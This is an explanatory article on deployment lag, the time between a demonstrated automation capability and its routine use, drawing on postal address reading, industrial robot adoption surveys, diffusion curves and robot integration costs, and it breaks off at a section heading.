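# Deployment Lag: How Long Demonstrated AI Capabilities Take to Become Working Automation

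## What is deployment lag, and how is it measured?

Deployment lag is the time between the first convincing demonstration that a machine can do a task and the point at which machines routinely do it in a stated share of the workplaces where the task comes up. Every kind of automation, from farm tractors to factory robots, has such a lag, and it can last decades. The length of the lag is disputed for AI because models now gain new abilities within months, and nobody is sure how fast ordinary workplaces will use them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. Others expect capable AI to go into service within a few years, partly because it could help with its own installation. Some of this disagreement is about how quickly adoption will happen, but some arises because people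 measure the lag using different start and end points.

### One task, from the laboratory to routine use

The United States Postal Service left unusually good data on one task, reading handwritten addresses. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported a neural network that read handwritten zip code digits with a 1% error rate after rejecting about 9% of them as too uncertain. The digits came from the Postal Service, but the conditions were easy because the network received each one as a separate image of standard size.

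A product has to handle everything such a test leaves out. Software for a sorting plant must find the address on the envelope, pick out the words, and read street and city names as well as digits. "You would be surprised where you find the address on some mail," a Postal Service manager told Mayer (1999), in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*. The handwriting recognition method that went into service came from the University at Buffalo. At its core was a lexicon, a list of possible words with which the software compared each handwritten word, as Govindaraju (2016) explains in *Reading the Handwriting on the Letter*.

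Next, a pilot has to show that the system can handle ordinary input in the ordinary flow of work, and that its failures do little harm. Brian Tanton, in the trade magazine Mailing Systems Technology, described how his company, Lockheed Martin, first fitted its reader into the plants. When a sorting machine could not read a letter, it sprayed a fluorescent barcode on the envelope and sent an image to the reader. About 30 minutes later the letter went through again, and the barcode linked it to any address the reader had found. Letters that still had no address went to a person, as they would have without the reader. This kept the reliability threshold low, meaning the success rate above which running a system is cheaper or safer than keeping a person on the task. The threshold needed to be low because in 1995, six years after the 1% error rate in the laboratory, the reader could handle 2%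 of handwritten addresses.

The Buffalo software went on trial at 20 sites in late 1996 and into plants across the country during 1997, and the share of handwritten addresses that the system read rose to 23%. Somebody also has to find it worth paying for. Here the Postal Service offered the suppliers a share of its cost savings in return for better recognition, and by 1998 the figure was 52%. Tanton was describing his own company's product, but Mayer's figure for July 1999, from the Postal Service itself, is almost the same at 53%. (Mayer dates the 2% to 1997, which would make the climb steeper still.)

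A system usually takes longer to spread from its first users to the rest than it did here, where one organisation owned all the plants and could make one decision for all of them. This step can take many years when thousands of firms must each decide, find the money and meet the integration cost (everything beyond the price of the machine that it takes to make a system work in a particular workplace). Australia Post and Britain's Royal Mail later licensed the Buffalo system.

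Routine use arrived gradually, and the best record of it is the number of people still doing the work. In 1994 the Postal Service opened a centre in Salt Lake City where "keyers" typed in addresses from images the machines could not read. It was meant to run for ten years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). In 1997 there were 55 such centres, and their 32,000 employees keyed 19 billion letters. By 2014, on Govindaraju's figures, machines sorted 98% of handwritten mail without help, and one centre with 1,600 employees remained. It was still open on its thirtieth anniversary. USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) reports that it had more than 730 staff and handled 2.3 million images a day, and that machines could read about 99% of addresses.

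So the lag for this task was about eight years if deployment means a national rollout, nine if it means machines reading half the handwriting, and between nine and 25 if it means machines reading nearly all of it.

Narayanan divides the same path into invention, innovation and diffusion, and splits diffusion into early adoption and a later stage in which organisations adapt to the technology. He matches each stage with a different measure: benchmarks for new methods, "uplift" studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation. A good result on one measure is weak evidence of a good result on the next. His example is that AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions.

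### Terms that are easy to confuse

People who say AI is "being used" or "doing the job" often conflate four questions. For handwritten addresses in July 1999, each question had a different answer.

| Term | Meaning | Handwritten addresses, July 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated capability | A task that a system has completed at least under test conditions, whatever the cost or failure rate | Yes, for single digits since 1989 |
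| Adoption rate | The share of firms, plants or workers that use the technology at all | 100% of mail processing sites |
| Depth of use | How much of an adopter's work the technology does | About 53% of hand-addressed mail |
| Automation | A machine doing a task that a person would otherwise do | Yes for that 53%, no for the mail that people still read |

The keyers worked all day at computers that showed them every image, but they still did the reading themselves. A task is not automated if a person uses a tool to do it.

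People writing about AI most often confuse adoption rate with depth of use. Narayanan cites early survey figures, now out of date, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Someone could quote the first figure as proof of very fast deployment and someone else the second as proof of very slow deployment, without either getting the facts wrong.

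### Where the clock starts and stops

The industrial robot has a longer and messier history. George Devol applied for a patent on a programmable arm in 1954 and received it in 1961, according to *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981). That year Unimation, the company that grew out of the patent, took its robot to a trade show in Chicago. George Munson (2010), one of the company's engineers, recalled that the arm could spell out short phrases with metal letters and that its hydraulic system leaked badly. Also in 1961, General Motors installed the first of these robots at a plant in New Jersey, where it dropped red-hot door handles and other castings into cooling liquid. Its price was $25,000, and development had cost $5 million, according to *Happy 'Big 5-0' Robot!* (Weber, 2011).

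Unimation took much longer to make a profit: 19 years, according to *The Curious History of Robots* (2024), an account by the trade association AMT. The year of that first profit depends on when the count starts. Counting from 1956, when Devol met his business partner Joseph Engelberger according to the National Inventors Hall of Fame's *The Invention of the Industrial Robot*, gives 1975, the usual date. Counting from 1961, the founding year that AMT gives, puts it in 1980. Either way, robots were not an obvious success in the mid-1970s. Excell's *This week in 1975* reprints a verdict from the magazine *The Engineer* that even in specialised tasks robots would need much more research before they paid.

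Ayres and Miller collected estimates that the United States had about 200 robots in 1970 and about 4,000 at the end of 1980. The lag to the end of 1980 is 26 years from the patent application, 19 from the first factory installation and five from Unimation's first profit in 1975. The lag from the patent application to the first user is seven years. These figures are all correct, but none of them measures how long it took for half of the possible users to have a robot. That point was still far off in 1981, as six firms owned almost 30% of the country's robots.

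A patent application describes a machine without demonstrating it, so under the definition used here, the robot's deployment lag starts in 1961 or slightly earlier. The definition also ties the lag to a specific task, because unloading a casting press and welding a car body are different jobs. Munson recalled that car bodies used to hang from a conveyor that never stopped, and that working on them took more skill and intelligence than the robot had. Welding robots became established only after General Motors rebuilt its plant at Lordstown, Ohio, in 1969, around lines that moved the body from one fixed position to the next. A single start date for "the robot" would count the years before that rebuilding as slow adoption of welding robots, even though factories then had little use for them.

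### The S-shaped curve

The spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of its possible users is its diffusion. Plotted over time, it tends to look like a stretched letter S: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few possible users remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

share = K / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here *share* is the proportion of workplaces using the technology at time *t*, and exp is the exponential function. The ceiling *K* is the share that will eventually adopt the technology, and the midpoint *t0* is the time when the share reaches *K*/2. The rate *k* sets how steep the curve is. With *k* = 0.3 a year, the share grows by about 35% a year while it is still far below the ceiling.

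A common measure of speed is the time the curve takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. At 10%, the denominator equals 10, so exp(−k(t − t0)) = 9 and t = t0 − ln(9)/k. At 90%, the denominator equals 10/9, so the exponential term is 1/9 and t = t0 + ln(9)/k. The difference is 2 ln(9)/k, or about 4.4/k, which is about 15 years when k = 0.3 and 44 years when k = 0.1.

This figure leaves out the time before adoption starts to rise. Two technologies with the same k can have very different deployment lags if one of them first spends a decade in the laboratory. Address reading spent nearly that long there.

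Analysts estimate k by rearranging the formula into a straight line. In the notation used here, the version in the technical note *Rate of adoption* is ln[share/(K − share)] = k(t − t0), so the slope of the line is k. Because the left-hand side includes the ceiling, K, analysts need to know it before they can draw the line, but nobody knows it early in a technology's life.

Early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. For example, suppose two technologies both have k = 0.3. One will end up in 20% of workplaces, with its midpoint in year 15, and the other will end up in 80%, with its midpoint in year 19.6.

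| Year | Share if the ceiling is 20% | Share if the ceiling is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| 5 | 0.95% | 0.98% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| 15 | 10% | 16% |
| 20 | 16% | 42% |
| 30 | 20% | 77% |

No survey could tell the two technologies apart in year 5, and few could in year 10. Both adoption curves grow almost exponentially while they are far below their ceilings, so the one with the higher ceiling and later midpoint produces the same early numbers as the other. By year 20, the first technology is a niche product and the second is becoming standard equipment. If lag is defined as the time until half of all workplaces adopt a technology, it is undefined for the first one, which never reaches that level.

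Guessing the ceiling correctly does not rescue the forecast if growth is uneven. Take Tanton's figures for handwriting, 2% in 1995 and 52% in 1998, and assume a ceiling of 100%, which was about right in the end. The logistic curve through those two points has k of about 1.3 and predicts 80% for 1999. The actual figure that July was 53%. The Postal Service was then hoping for 80% by 2001; in Tanton's later account, the target date for 80% is 2004. Recognition improved in jumps as new software arrived, and the hardest handwriting was left until last. (This is depth of use at one organisation, so it is a stretch to expect a curve made for adoption to fit it, but people do extrapolate AI usage figures in just this way.)

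Ceilings also move. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, compared two models of how semi-dwarf wheat spread among American farms. A model that let the ceiling shift, the technology change, and farmers abandon it fitted the data better than a standard logistic curve. Ayres and Miller expected something similar for robots in 1981. Robots then did repetitive work such as spot welding and spray painting, but Ayres and Miller thought that robots with sensors would go on to inspection and assembly, which would make robots useful in more workplaces. Estimating the ceiling K for a technology that is still improving quickly therefore partly means forecasting what the technology will become.

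The length of the lag matters for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, because it determines how closely AI's effects on the world follow the growth of its abilities. It also matters for warning time, the interval between a signal that could prompt action and the harm or change it warns of. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The lag partly determines how much evidence they can gather before the effects arrive.

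## How far have industrial robots spread through factories?

Industrial robots are a good test of how long deployment lag can last, because factories have used them since 1961 and official surveys now record which plants have them. About six decades after the first installation, between 6% and 11% of American manufacturing plants had at least one robot, depending on which plants are counted. In Germany, the share was about 8%. Plants with robots employ a larger share of manufacturing workers, about a quarter in the United States and 30% in Germany.

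### The American surveys

The US Census Bureau added questions about robots to its Annual Survey of Manufactures starting with the 2018 survey. It asked how many robots each plant had in operation, how many it had bought that year and how much it had spent on robotic equipment. The bureau counts a plant as having robots if any of these numbers is above zero. *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) reports that, by this definition, 9.8% of plants had robots in 2018 and 11.1% in 2019. These plants were larger than average, so they employed 22.5% of manufacturing workers in 2018 and 25.7% in 2019. Those shares include everyone at a plant with robots, even people who never work near one.

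For 2022 the bureau moved the questions to the Economic Census, which it takes every five years, and the share of plants with robots was 6.4%, according to *The Robots Nobody Bought*, a Substack essay on the Census tables. For this to reflect a real decline since 2019, about two in five robot-using plants would have had to give up their robots, which almost certainly did not happen. On the essay's figures, plants with robots still employed a quarter of all manufacturing workers, about the same as in 2019. Plants also very rarely give robots up. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2023) found that of the 616 plants in its sample that had used robots, only two got rid of all of them between 2014 and 2018.

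The explanation probably lies in the small plants. About 187,000 of the country's 289,000 manufacturing plants were too small to receive a form in the annual survey, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain, and the bureau filled in their basic data from administrative records or estimated them. It sent forms to roughly half of the other 102,000: all the large plants, plus a sample of the rest in which bigger plants had better odds of selection. If 11.1% is the rate among those 102,000 plants, about 11,300 of them had robots. Suppose that the 187,000 small plants had robots at a rate of 1.6%, the essay's figure for plants with five workers or fewer in 2022. That adds about 3,000 plants, and the rate for all 289,000 comes to about 5%. On this rough arithmetic, the share of plants with robots rose from 5% in 2019 to 6.4% in 2022. (Some of the small plants must have had more than five workers,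 which would push the 5% up a little.)

Missing answers add more uncertainty. The Census Bureau's tables for 2018 and 2019 include imputed values, which are estimates that statisticians substitute for answers plants did not give. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered these good enough for totals but too noisy for individual plants, so they analyzed only the roughly 35,000 plants that answered. The response rate for the 2022 census was 60%, according to the bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025). Under the rules in the bureau's *2022 Economic Census Methodology*, many small single-plant firms did not receive a questionnaire. The bureau also revised its 2018 and 2019 robot figures in a later release, *Annual Survey of Manufactures Industrial Robotic Equipment*. The rise from 9.8% to 11.1% comes from the first release, so it is weak evidence of how fast robots were spreading.

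The bureau's separate survey of firms, the Annual Business Survey, gives quite different results. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Automation and the Workforce*, analysed a round that sampled more than 300,000 firms in all sectors. Only 2% of firms had used robots between 2016 and 2018, but those firms employed 45% of manufacturing workers, twice the share in the plant survey for 2018. Much of the gap must come from counting firms instead of plants, because a company with robots in one of its ten plants brings the workers of all ten into the total. The firm survey also covered three years instead of one. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even single-plant firms often gave seemingly inconsistent answers to the two surveys. Differences of a few percentage points between surveys of this kind probably don't mean much.

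### Size, age and place

Plant size predicts robot use better than anything else in the American data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found robots in about 3% of plants with fewer than 20 workers, 8–9% of those with 20 to 99, 19–20% of those with 100 to 249, and 26–29% of those with 250 or more. The 2022 census figures in *The Robots Nobody Bought* also rise with plant size, from 1.6% of the smallest plants to 41% of those with 1,000 or more workers. But very large plants are so rare that they make up only about 2% of the plants with robots.

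After accounting for plant size, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that plants owned by large firms were no more likely to have robots than plants owned by small ones, and perhaps slightly less likely. This fits better with a fixed cost that each plant has to spread over its own output than with small plants lacking robots only because their owners are short of money. If money were the only obstacle, a rich parent company should make a difference.

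The age of the plant makes little difference either. Among plants with 100 to 249 workers, 18.8% of those no more than five years old had robots, compared with 19.7% of those that had been open for at least 42 years. Waiting for old buildings and layouts to wear out is therefore probably not what has held robots back, at least in recent decades. If robots spread mainly when new factories designed around them replaced old ones, young plants would be much more likely to have robots than old plants of the same size.

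Robots also cluster in certain places. The tenth of urban areas with the most robots had more than 77% of the national total, and in half of the areas almost no plant reported any. This is partly because robot use varies by industry. In 2018, 39.3% of workers in transportation equipment were at plants with robots, compared with 3.8% in leather goods. Michigan led the states in 2019, with 39.5% of its manufacturing workers at plants with robots, according to *The Midwest and Great Plains Are Regional Leaders in Industrial Robot Usage* (2022) from ITIF, a Washington think tank. Michigan's share was still about 40% in the 2022 census.

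Robot use also varies by location within the same industry. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked states by robot use in transportation equipment, an average of 39% of plants had robots in the top quarter of states and less than 1% in the bottom quarter. Some of this gap may arise because the industry code covers both car factories and boatyards. They also found that a plant was more likely to have robots if other local plants in its industry did. This could be because firms learn from their neighbours, a standard explanation for S-shaped diffusion curves, or because they share customers or a pool of skilled workers. Areas with unusually many robot-using plants for their mix of industries, which the researchers call Robot Hubs, tend to have more union members and at least one system integrator, a firm that installs robots for others. The data cover only one year, so they can't show whether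 integrators bring robots to an area or follow their customers there.

### Germany

Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States. Deng and colleagues measured how widely German plants use them by adding questions to the 2019 round of the IAB Establishment Panel, an annual survey of nearly 16,000 workplaces drawn from about two million employers. They asked whether each plant had used robots in any year from 2014 to 2018 and, if so, how many.

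In 2018, 8.22% of manufacturing plants had robots. The share was highest in plastics and motor vehicles, at about a quarter of plants. The 8.22% is weighted to correct for the large number of big plants in the sample. The unweighted figure is 14.5%, so here too the national rate depends heavily on how small plants are treated.

| Survey | What it counts | Share with robots | Share of manufacturing workers employed there |
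|---|---|---|---|
| US Annual Survey of Manufactures, 2018 | Manufacturing plants | 9.8% | 22.5% |
| US Annual Survey of Manufactures, 2019 | Manufacturing plants | 11.1% | 25.7% |
| US Economic Census, 2022 | Manufacturing plants | 6.4% | About 25% |
| US Annual Business Survey, 2016–18 | Firms in all sectors | 2% | 45% |
| IAB Establishment Panel, Germany, 2018 | Manufacturing plants | 8.22% | About 30% |

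Germany's higher robot density seems to come from heavy use in a small share of plants. The 5% of robot-using plants with the most robots had 52% of the country's robots. In manufacturing, the median robot user had two robots, while the top tenth averaged 40. A plant with two robots and a car factory with several hundred count equally towards the adoption rate.

The German survey also provides a rare plant-level measure of change over time. The share of manufacturing plants with robots rose from 5.16% in 2014 to 8.22% in 2018, growth of about 12% a year. In the sample, around 30% of the plants with robots in 2018 had acquired their first one since 2014. The growth rate may be a little too high, because Deng and colleagues worked backwards from plants that still existed in 2019, which leaves out any robot-using plants that had closed by then. Still, robots were evidently reaching new plants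 at a good pace more than 50 years after the first installation.

### How quickly the first users took them up

In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, the economist Edwin Mansfield (1988) studied the early years of robot adoption using random samples of 100 major American firms and 75 Japanese ones. He measured how long each industry took to go from its first use of a robot to use by half of the major potential users. The average was about 12 years across ten American industries and about eight years across four Japanese ones. Carmakers took 15 years in the United States and six in Japan, while the electrical equipment industry took 17 years in the United States and two in Japan.

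Twelve years was slow by American standards. Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal according to programmed instructions and were an important forerunner of robots, had taken only about five years. Mansfield attributed Japan's faster uptake entirely to its later start, because Japanese firms could learn from what American firms had already tried. That would be encouraging for late adopters of any technology, but he studied only four Japanese industries.

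Japanese firms also installed many more robots once they had begun. Depending on the industry, they had four to eight times as many per worker in 1985 as American firms, although the robots were much the same in both countries. Mansfield attributed much of this gap to the return that managers required. Japanese firms often accepted 20% a year, while American firms frequently insisted on 30% or more. He estimated from the Japanese firms' data that they would have used at most half as many robots if they had applied the American requirement.

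Half of the major firms adopted robots within 12 years, yet only about a tenth of plants had them decades later. Mansfield's figure for firms is higher because he looked at large companies in industries that suited robots, and he counted a company as a user as soon as it had a robot anywhere. He also measured from the first use in each industry, which could be years after robots first worked elsewhere. Deng and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey of plants in five manufacturing industries from 1988, the year Mansfield's article came out. It found that 7.7% of plants used pick-and-place robots, which lift a part in one spot and set it down in another. Other types of robot would raise that figure, but the typical plant was still far from having a robot at a time when the typical large American manufacturer already used them.

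Company size mattered just as much in Japan. Tani (1987), in *Enterprise Size and its Impact on Penetration of Industrial Robots*, estimated that small and medium-sized companies had about a tenth as many robots per worker as large ones in 1984. The exact figure is uncertain because Tani had to assume how robot sales to smaller companies had grown before 1984, but the gap is still wide under a different assumption in the same paper.

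### Years behind Japan

Tani also worked out how many years other countries trailed Japan. For Tani (1987), in *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*, the first job was to make the national counts comparable. Japan's industry association included hand-operated manipulators and machines with one fixed sequence of movements, which other countries did not call robots, so Tani left them out. He then divided each country's robots by its manufacturing employment to get a density. On a logarithmic scale, the densities of six large countries between 1974 and 1985 rose along roughly parallel lines, and he fitted a single equation to all of them:

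log10(density) = A + b + a·t

Here *t* is the year, *A* is a constant, and *a* is a slope that all the countries share. The term *b* shifts the line up or down for each country and is zero for Japan. The estimated slope was 0.1675, so density grew by 47% a year, since 10 to the power of 0.1675 is 1.47.

Dividing a country's shift by the slope gives its lag behind Japan in years. The American shift was −0.7285, so American density was typically a little under a fifth of Japan's. Closing that gap at the common rate of growth takes 0.7285/0.1675, or 4.3, years. By the same calculation, West Germany was 4.9 years behind Japan, Italy 5.8, France 6.3 and Britain 7.5.

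The method depends on the lines being parallel, but the American line was not parallel to Japan's. In 1974 the United States had 0.059 robots per thousand workers and Japan had 0.083, a gap of less than one year at 47% annual growth. By 1985 American density had reached 1.036, which Japan had passed between 1979 and 1980, so the United States was more than five years behind. Tani noted an American slowdown in the late 1970s. His estimate of a 4.3-year lag is an average over a period in which the lag grew several times longer. Britain fits the method better. Japan had reached Britain's 1985 density about seven years earlier.

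The size of Japan's lead also depends on how robots are defined. Tani counted 93,000 Japanese robots in 1985. A stricter count in his appendix, which leaves out simpler machines that follow a variable but preset sequence, comes to about 65,500. Using that number for Japan would cut its lead over every other country by almost a year.

National lags also varied widely by task. About 40% of robots sold in Japan from 1982 to 1985 did assembly, mostly in the electrical and electronics industry. In other countries the share was only about 10%, and the main use was welding in car factories. Tani put Japan's density of welding robots at more than twice the European level and its density of assembly robots at more than 20 times the level elsewhere. At 47% annual growth, a twofold gap is a lag of a little under two years and a 20-fold gap is a lag of nearly eight, so the long lag was mainly in assembly.

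### What happened to the 47%

Tani suggested that Japan's curve could help predict the future of robots in other countries. This was a reasonable idea in the mid-1980s, as robot density in Japan had grown about 90-fold in 11 years. If the number of American robots had kept growing at 47% a year, it would have risen from 20,000 in 1985 to almost 140,000 by 1990 and passed 390,000 in 1993. The United States had about 390,000 robots in 2024, 31 years later than this projection, going by the shares and totals in *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body that compiles worldwide robot counts.

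Robot densities show the same pattern. The table compares Tani's figures for 1985 with the 2024 figures in IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, both in robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers.

| Country | 1985 | 2024 | Average growth a year | When growth of 47% would have reached the 2024 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 75 | 446 | 4.7% | 1990 |
| United States | 10 | 307 | 9.1% | 1994 |
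| Germany (West Germany in 1985) | 12 | 449 | 9.8% | 1995 |

The two sources may define robots and workers differently, but no plausible difference would explain a gap of about 30 years. The slowdown had already begun when Tani was writing, and he mentions reports that growth in robot use had slowed in some countries in 1986. The early exponential growth ended while the great majority of plants still had no robot.

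The same gap in robot density also means a longer lag when growth is slower. In Tani's data, the United States and Japan typically differed by a factor of about 5.4, a gap that takes 4.3 years to close at 47% annual growth. At the 9.1% a year that American density later averaged, it takes about 19 years. So Tani's method gives short lags partly because he applied it to a period of very fast growth. The ranking has also changed. Germany now has slightly more robots per worker than Japan, and South Korea has far more than either, with 1,220 per 10,000 workers.

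### Five million robots, two-fifths of them in China

The world's factories had a record 5 million robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before and more than twice as many as seven years earlier. These figures come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a summary of its World Robotics 2026 report. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots that year, 11% more than in 2024. The total in operation grew by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots must have replaced old ones.

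China installed 354,000 industrial robots, or 59% of the world total. The United States came second with almost 38,500, followed by Japan with about 36,200, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with fewer than 25,000. Installations fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. IFR expects worldwide installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7% a year.

China's total passed 1 million robots in 2021 and 2 million in 2024, China Daily reported. That is growth of about 26% a year from an already large base, which makes China the best current example of fast deployment. Robots are also spreading across its industries. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), electronics took 96,400 of the 2025 installations, carmakers 78,900 (up 38%) and metal and machinery firms 78,700 (up 44%). IFR's president credits a national robotics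 strategy that began ten years ago. That may well be right, but China's manufacturing also grew enormously for many other reasons, and the strategy's effect can't be isolated from these figures.

China leads in total robots but not in robots per worker. IFR's 2025 report gave it 567 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, third in the world and well ahead of the United States. IFR has since adopted new labour data from China's statistics bureau and lowered its figure to 166, about half the American level. China has about 2 million robots, so the old figure implied about 36 million manufacturing workers and the new one implies 122 million. Michael used the same kind of calculation in *China's Robot Density is Overstated* to argue that IFR's earlier figure was too high. The revision also lowered the world average from 177 to 132. Anyone who used the old figure to judge how automated Chinese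 factories were would have overestimated it more than threefold.

IFR's totals also don't show how many plants have robots. China's growth could come from thousands of factories buying their first robot or from a few very large ones adding to the thousands they already have, and the effect on the lag would be very different. The plant surveys in Germany and the United States found both new adopters and extreme concentration, so it would be risky to assume either pattern for China.

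### How many plants could use a robot?

Many plants have no robot because none of their tasks suit one. These plants don't count towards the deployment lag, so the length of the lag depends on how many such plants there are.

The 2023 Annual Business Survey offers some evidence, because firms could answer that robots were "not applicable" to their business. According to *The Robots Nobody Bought*, 55% of manufacturers gave that answer, as did 71% of all firms, a group that includes many service businesses such as dental and law offices. Only 8.3% of manufacturers used robots, while about 30% used other specialised equipment and 31% used specialised software. If the remaining 45% of manufacturers are the potential users, about 18% of them had adopted robots. The true share is somewhat higher, because the 45% includes firms that answered "don't know". Judging by manufacturers' own answers,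 well under half of potential users had adopted robots 62 years after the first installation.

Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use robots. Among firms of all sectors that said robots applied to them, about 19% of those with one to four employees used them, compared with about 79% of those with 25,000 or more. The equivalent shares for specialised software are 78% and 92%. If the lag ends when half of the possible users have adopted robots, it is over among the largest firms but far from over among the smallest. The figures for the largest firms come from a few hundred companies and have wide margins of error, but not wide enough to explain the gap.

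These percentages may overstate robot use among small firms that have suitable work. An owner who believes a robot would cost too much to install may tick "not applicable", which removes the firm from the calculation. Only 4.1% of the smallest firms said that robots applied to them. If some of the others had suitable work but had ruled robots out because of the cost, the true rate of use among small firms that could use a robot is below 19%. But a workshop that makes a hundred different parts in small batches may also tick "not applicable" because today's robots cannot do its work, and the survey doesn't distinguish between these two reasons.

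The survey is also a poor guide to change over time. The share of all American firms using robots was 1.3% in the 2018 round, a figure that Deng and colleagues cite, then 2% in the 2019 round and 1.3% again in 2023. Changes in the questions or noise are more likely explanations than a real increase of half followed by a fall.

Robots were in use at 5.16% of German manufacturing plants in 2014 and 8.22% in 2018. Forecasts from these two figures depend heavily on the ceiling, the unknown share of plants that will eventually use robots. If every plant eventually has one, the logistic curve through the two points has a *k* of about 0.12, takes 35 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and reaches half of all plants around 2037, some 76 years after robots were first put to use in New Jersey. If the ceiling is instead 20% of plants, *k* is about 0.17 and the curve passed its midpoint in 2020.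 Robots would then have already reached half of the German plants that will ever use them, and most of the remaining growth would be in the number of robots per plant.

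## What does it cost to fit a robot or an AI system into a workplace?

Installing a factory robot usually costs several times as much as the robot itself, and a large plant that runs day and night recovers that money much faster than a small one. This is probably a big reason small plants so rarely have robots. AI software has integration costs too, but many firms can share the cost of building one system. Estimates of the share of suitable work that is worth paying to automate range from about a tenth to nearly all, depending on how widely firms share the cost.

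### What a robot needs besides the arm

To do useful work, a robot arm needs a gripper or another tool at its end, fixtures that hold each part in exactly the right place, and sensors and controls that coordinate it with the machines around it. Fences or light curtains have to keep people out of its reach. Someone must also assess the risks, write the program, test everything together and train the people who will run and repair it. Engineers call the complete installation a robot cell.

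The robot itself accounts for about 25% of the total cost of a working system, according to various studies cited in Soska (2010), *Guidelines for accurate budgeting for industrial robot systems*. In Soska's example, an $80,000 robot needs perhaps another $200,000 before it can work in production, which makes the robot 29% of the total. At one aerospace company, a $100,000 robot ended up costing $400,000. Soska's nine worksheets list what a buyer should budget for, down to spare parts, drawings and the cost of moving existing machines out of the way. Advertised robot prices can be misleading because some suppliers bid low on the robot and then list the controller, power unit or even the wrist as an optional extra.

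Newer estimates vary, but they also put the robot at well under half of the total cost. Julie Shah, a roboticist at MIT, told MIT Sloan that integration generally costs four to five times as much as the robot, which would make the robot 17–20% of the total. The design firm LANPDT's own estimate of the robot's share is higher, at 30–40%. It is a weaker source, but it gives a rough breakdown of the other costs.

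| Part of the cell | Share of installed cost | Typical spend |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm and controller | 30–40% | $40,000–90,000 |
| Gripper and tooling | 10–20% | $12,000–40,000 |
| Fixtures and presentation of parts | 10–15% | $10,000–30,000 |
| Safety guarding and scanners | 8–12% | $8,000–25,000 |
| Controls, integration and programming | 25–35% | $35,000–80,000 |
| Commissioning and training | 5–8% | $6,000–15,000 |

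The amounts add up to between $111,000 and $280,000. Automation World's *Robotic Welding Cells* puts a complete welding cell at $120,000 to $500,000 or more. Much cheaper set-ups are possible if the work needs little adaptation. *Models Matter* (2026), a study of robots that learn tasks involving physical contact, gives a figure of about $60,000 for its system, but that excludes the vision system, custom tooling and cell integration that industrial installations typically need.

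Robot arms have become far cheaper. Leigh, Lee and Kraft, in *Disparities in Robot Adoption among U.S. Manufacturers*, cite a price tracker showing that the typical industrial robot cost more than $130,000 in 1995 and less than $30,000 by the late 2010s. If the other costs fell more slowly, the arm's share of the total shrank, which could be why Shah's ratio is higher than Soska's.

### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

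The payback period is the time in which savings repay the money spent on an investment. Suppose that Soska's $280,000 cell replaces one worker on each shift and saves $50,000 per shift per year:

payback period = total cost / (yearly saving per shift × number of shifts)

| | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price ($280,000) | 5.6 years | 2.8 years | 1.9 years |
| Robot at half price ($240,000) | 4.8 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
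| Integration at half price ($180,000) | 3.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |

Halving the price of the robot cuts the total cost by 14%, while halving the cost of integration cuts it by 36%. Even if the robot were free, the integration would take four years to pay for itself on one shift. A manager who looked only at the robot's $80,000 price would expect a payback of 1.6 years.

The one-shift plant earns $50,000 a year on $280,000, a return of 18%. That is less than the 20% that Japanese firms in Mansfield's study often accepted in the 1980s, and well below the 30% or more that American firms frequently required. With integration at half price the return would be 28%, enough for many of the Japanese firms but not for many of the American ones. On two shifts at full price it is 36%, enough for both. (These simple percentages flatter the robot a little, because they ignore wear.)

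The calculation leaves out maintenance, interest, production lost during installation and the wages of whoever looks after the robot, as well as benefits such as steadier quality. It also assumes that the robot keeps up with the worker, which newer kinds of robot may not do. In *Models Matter*, one arm running for 24 hours would do about 75% of what a person does in an eight-hour shift.

Product changes can delay payback even more. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of AI models that control robots, cites several works in which frequent changes raise the cost of reprogramming. Suppose the product changes every three years and the plant must redo half the integration work each time, at a cost of $100,000. The one-shift plant would then need almost 12 years to get its money back. The three-shift plant would still need 1.9 years, because it breaks even before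 the first change.

This largely explains why large plants adopt first. They are more likely to run several shifts and to make the same part for years. A plant that installs ten identical cells also pays for most of the design work only once.

A shortage of money may also keep some plants from adopting robots. Leigh and colleagues cite earlier research that found financial constraints made plants less likely to adopt robots but did not affect their adoption of other technologies. The data came from 1994–2002, when robots cost much more.

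The number of shifts was just as important in a computer simulation from the 1980s. In *The Dynamics of Robots' Introduction in the Electric Appliances Industry*, Breiter and Gasparotti modelled an Italian manufacturer using cost data from a typical company. With three shifts, robots should have replaced workers immediately in almost every job robots could do, but with one shift, large-scale replacement was still several years away. Making the robots 30% more expensive delayed replacement only modestly.

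### The firms that install robots

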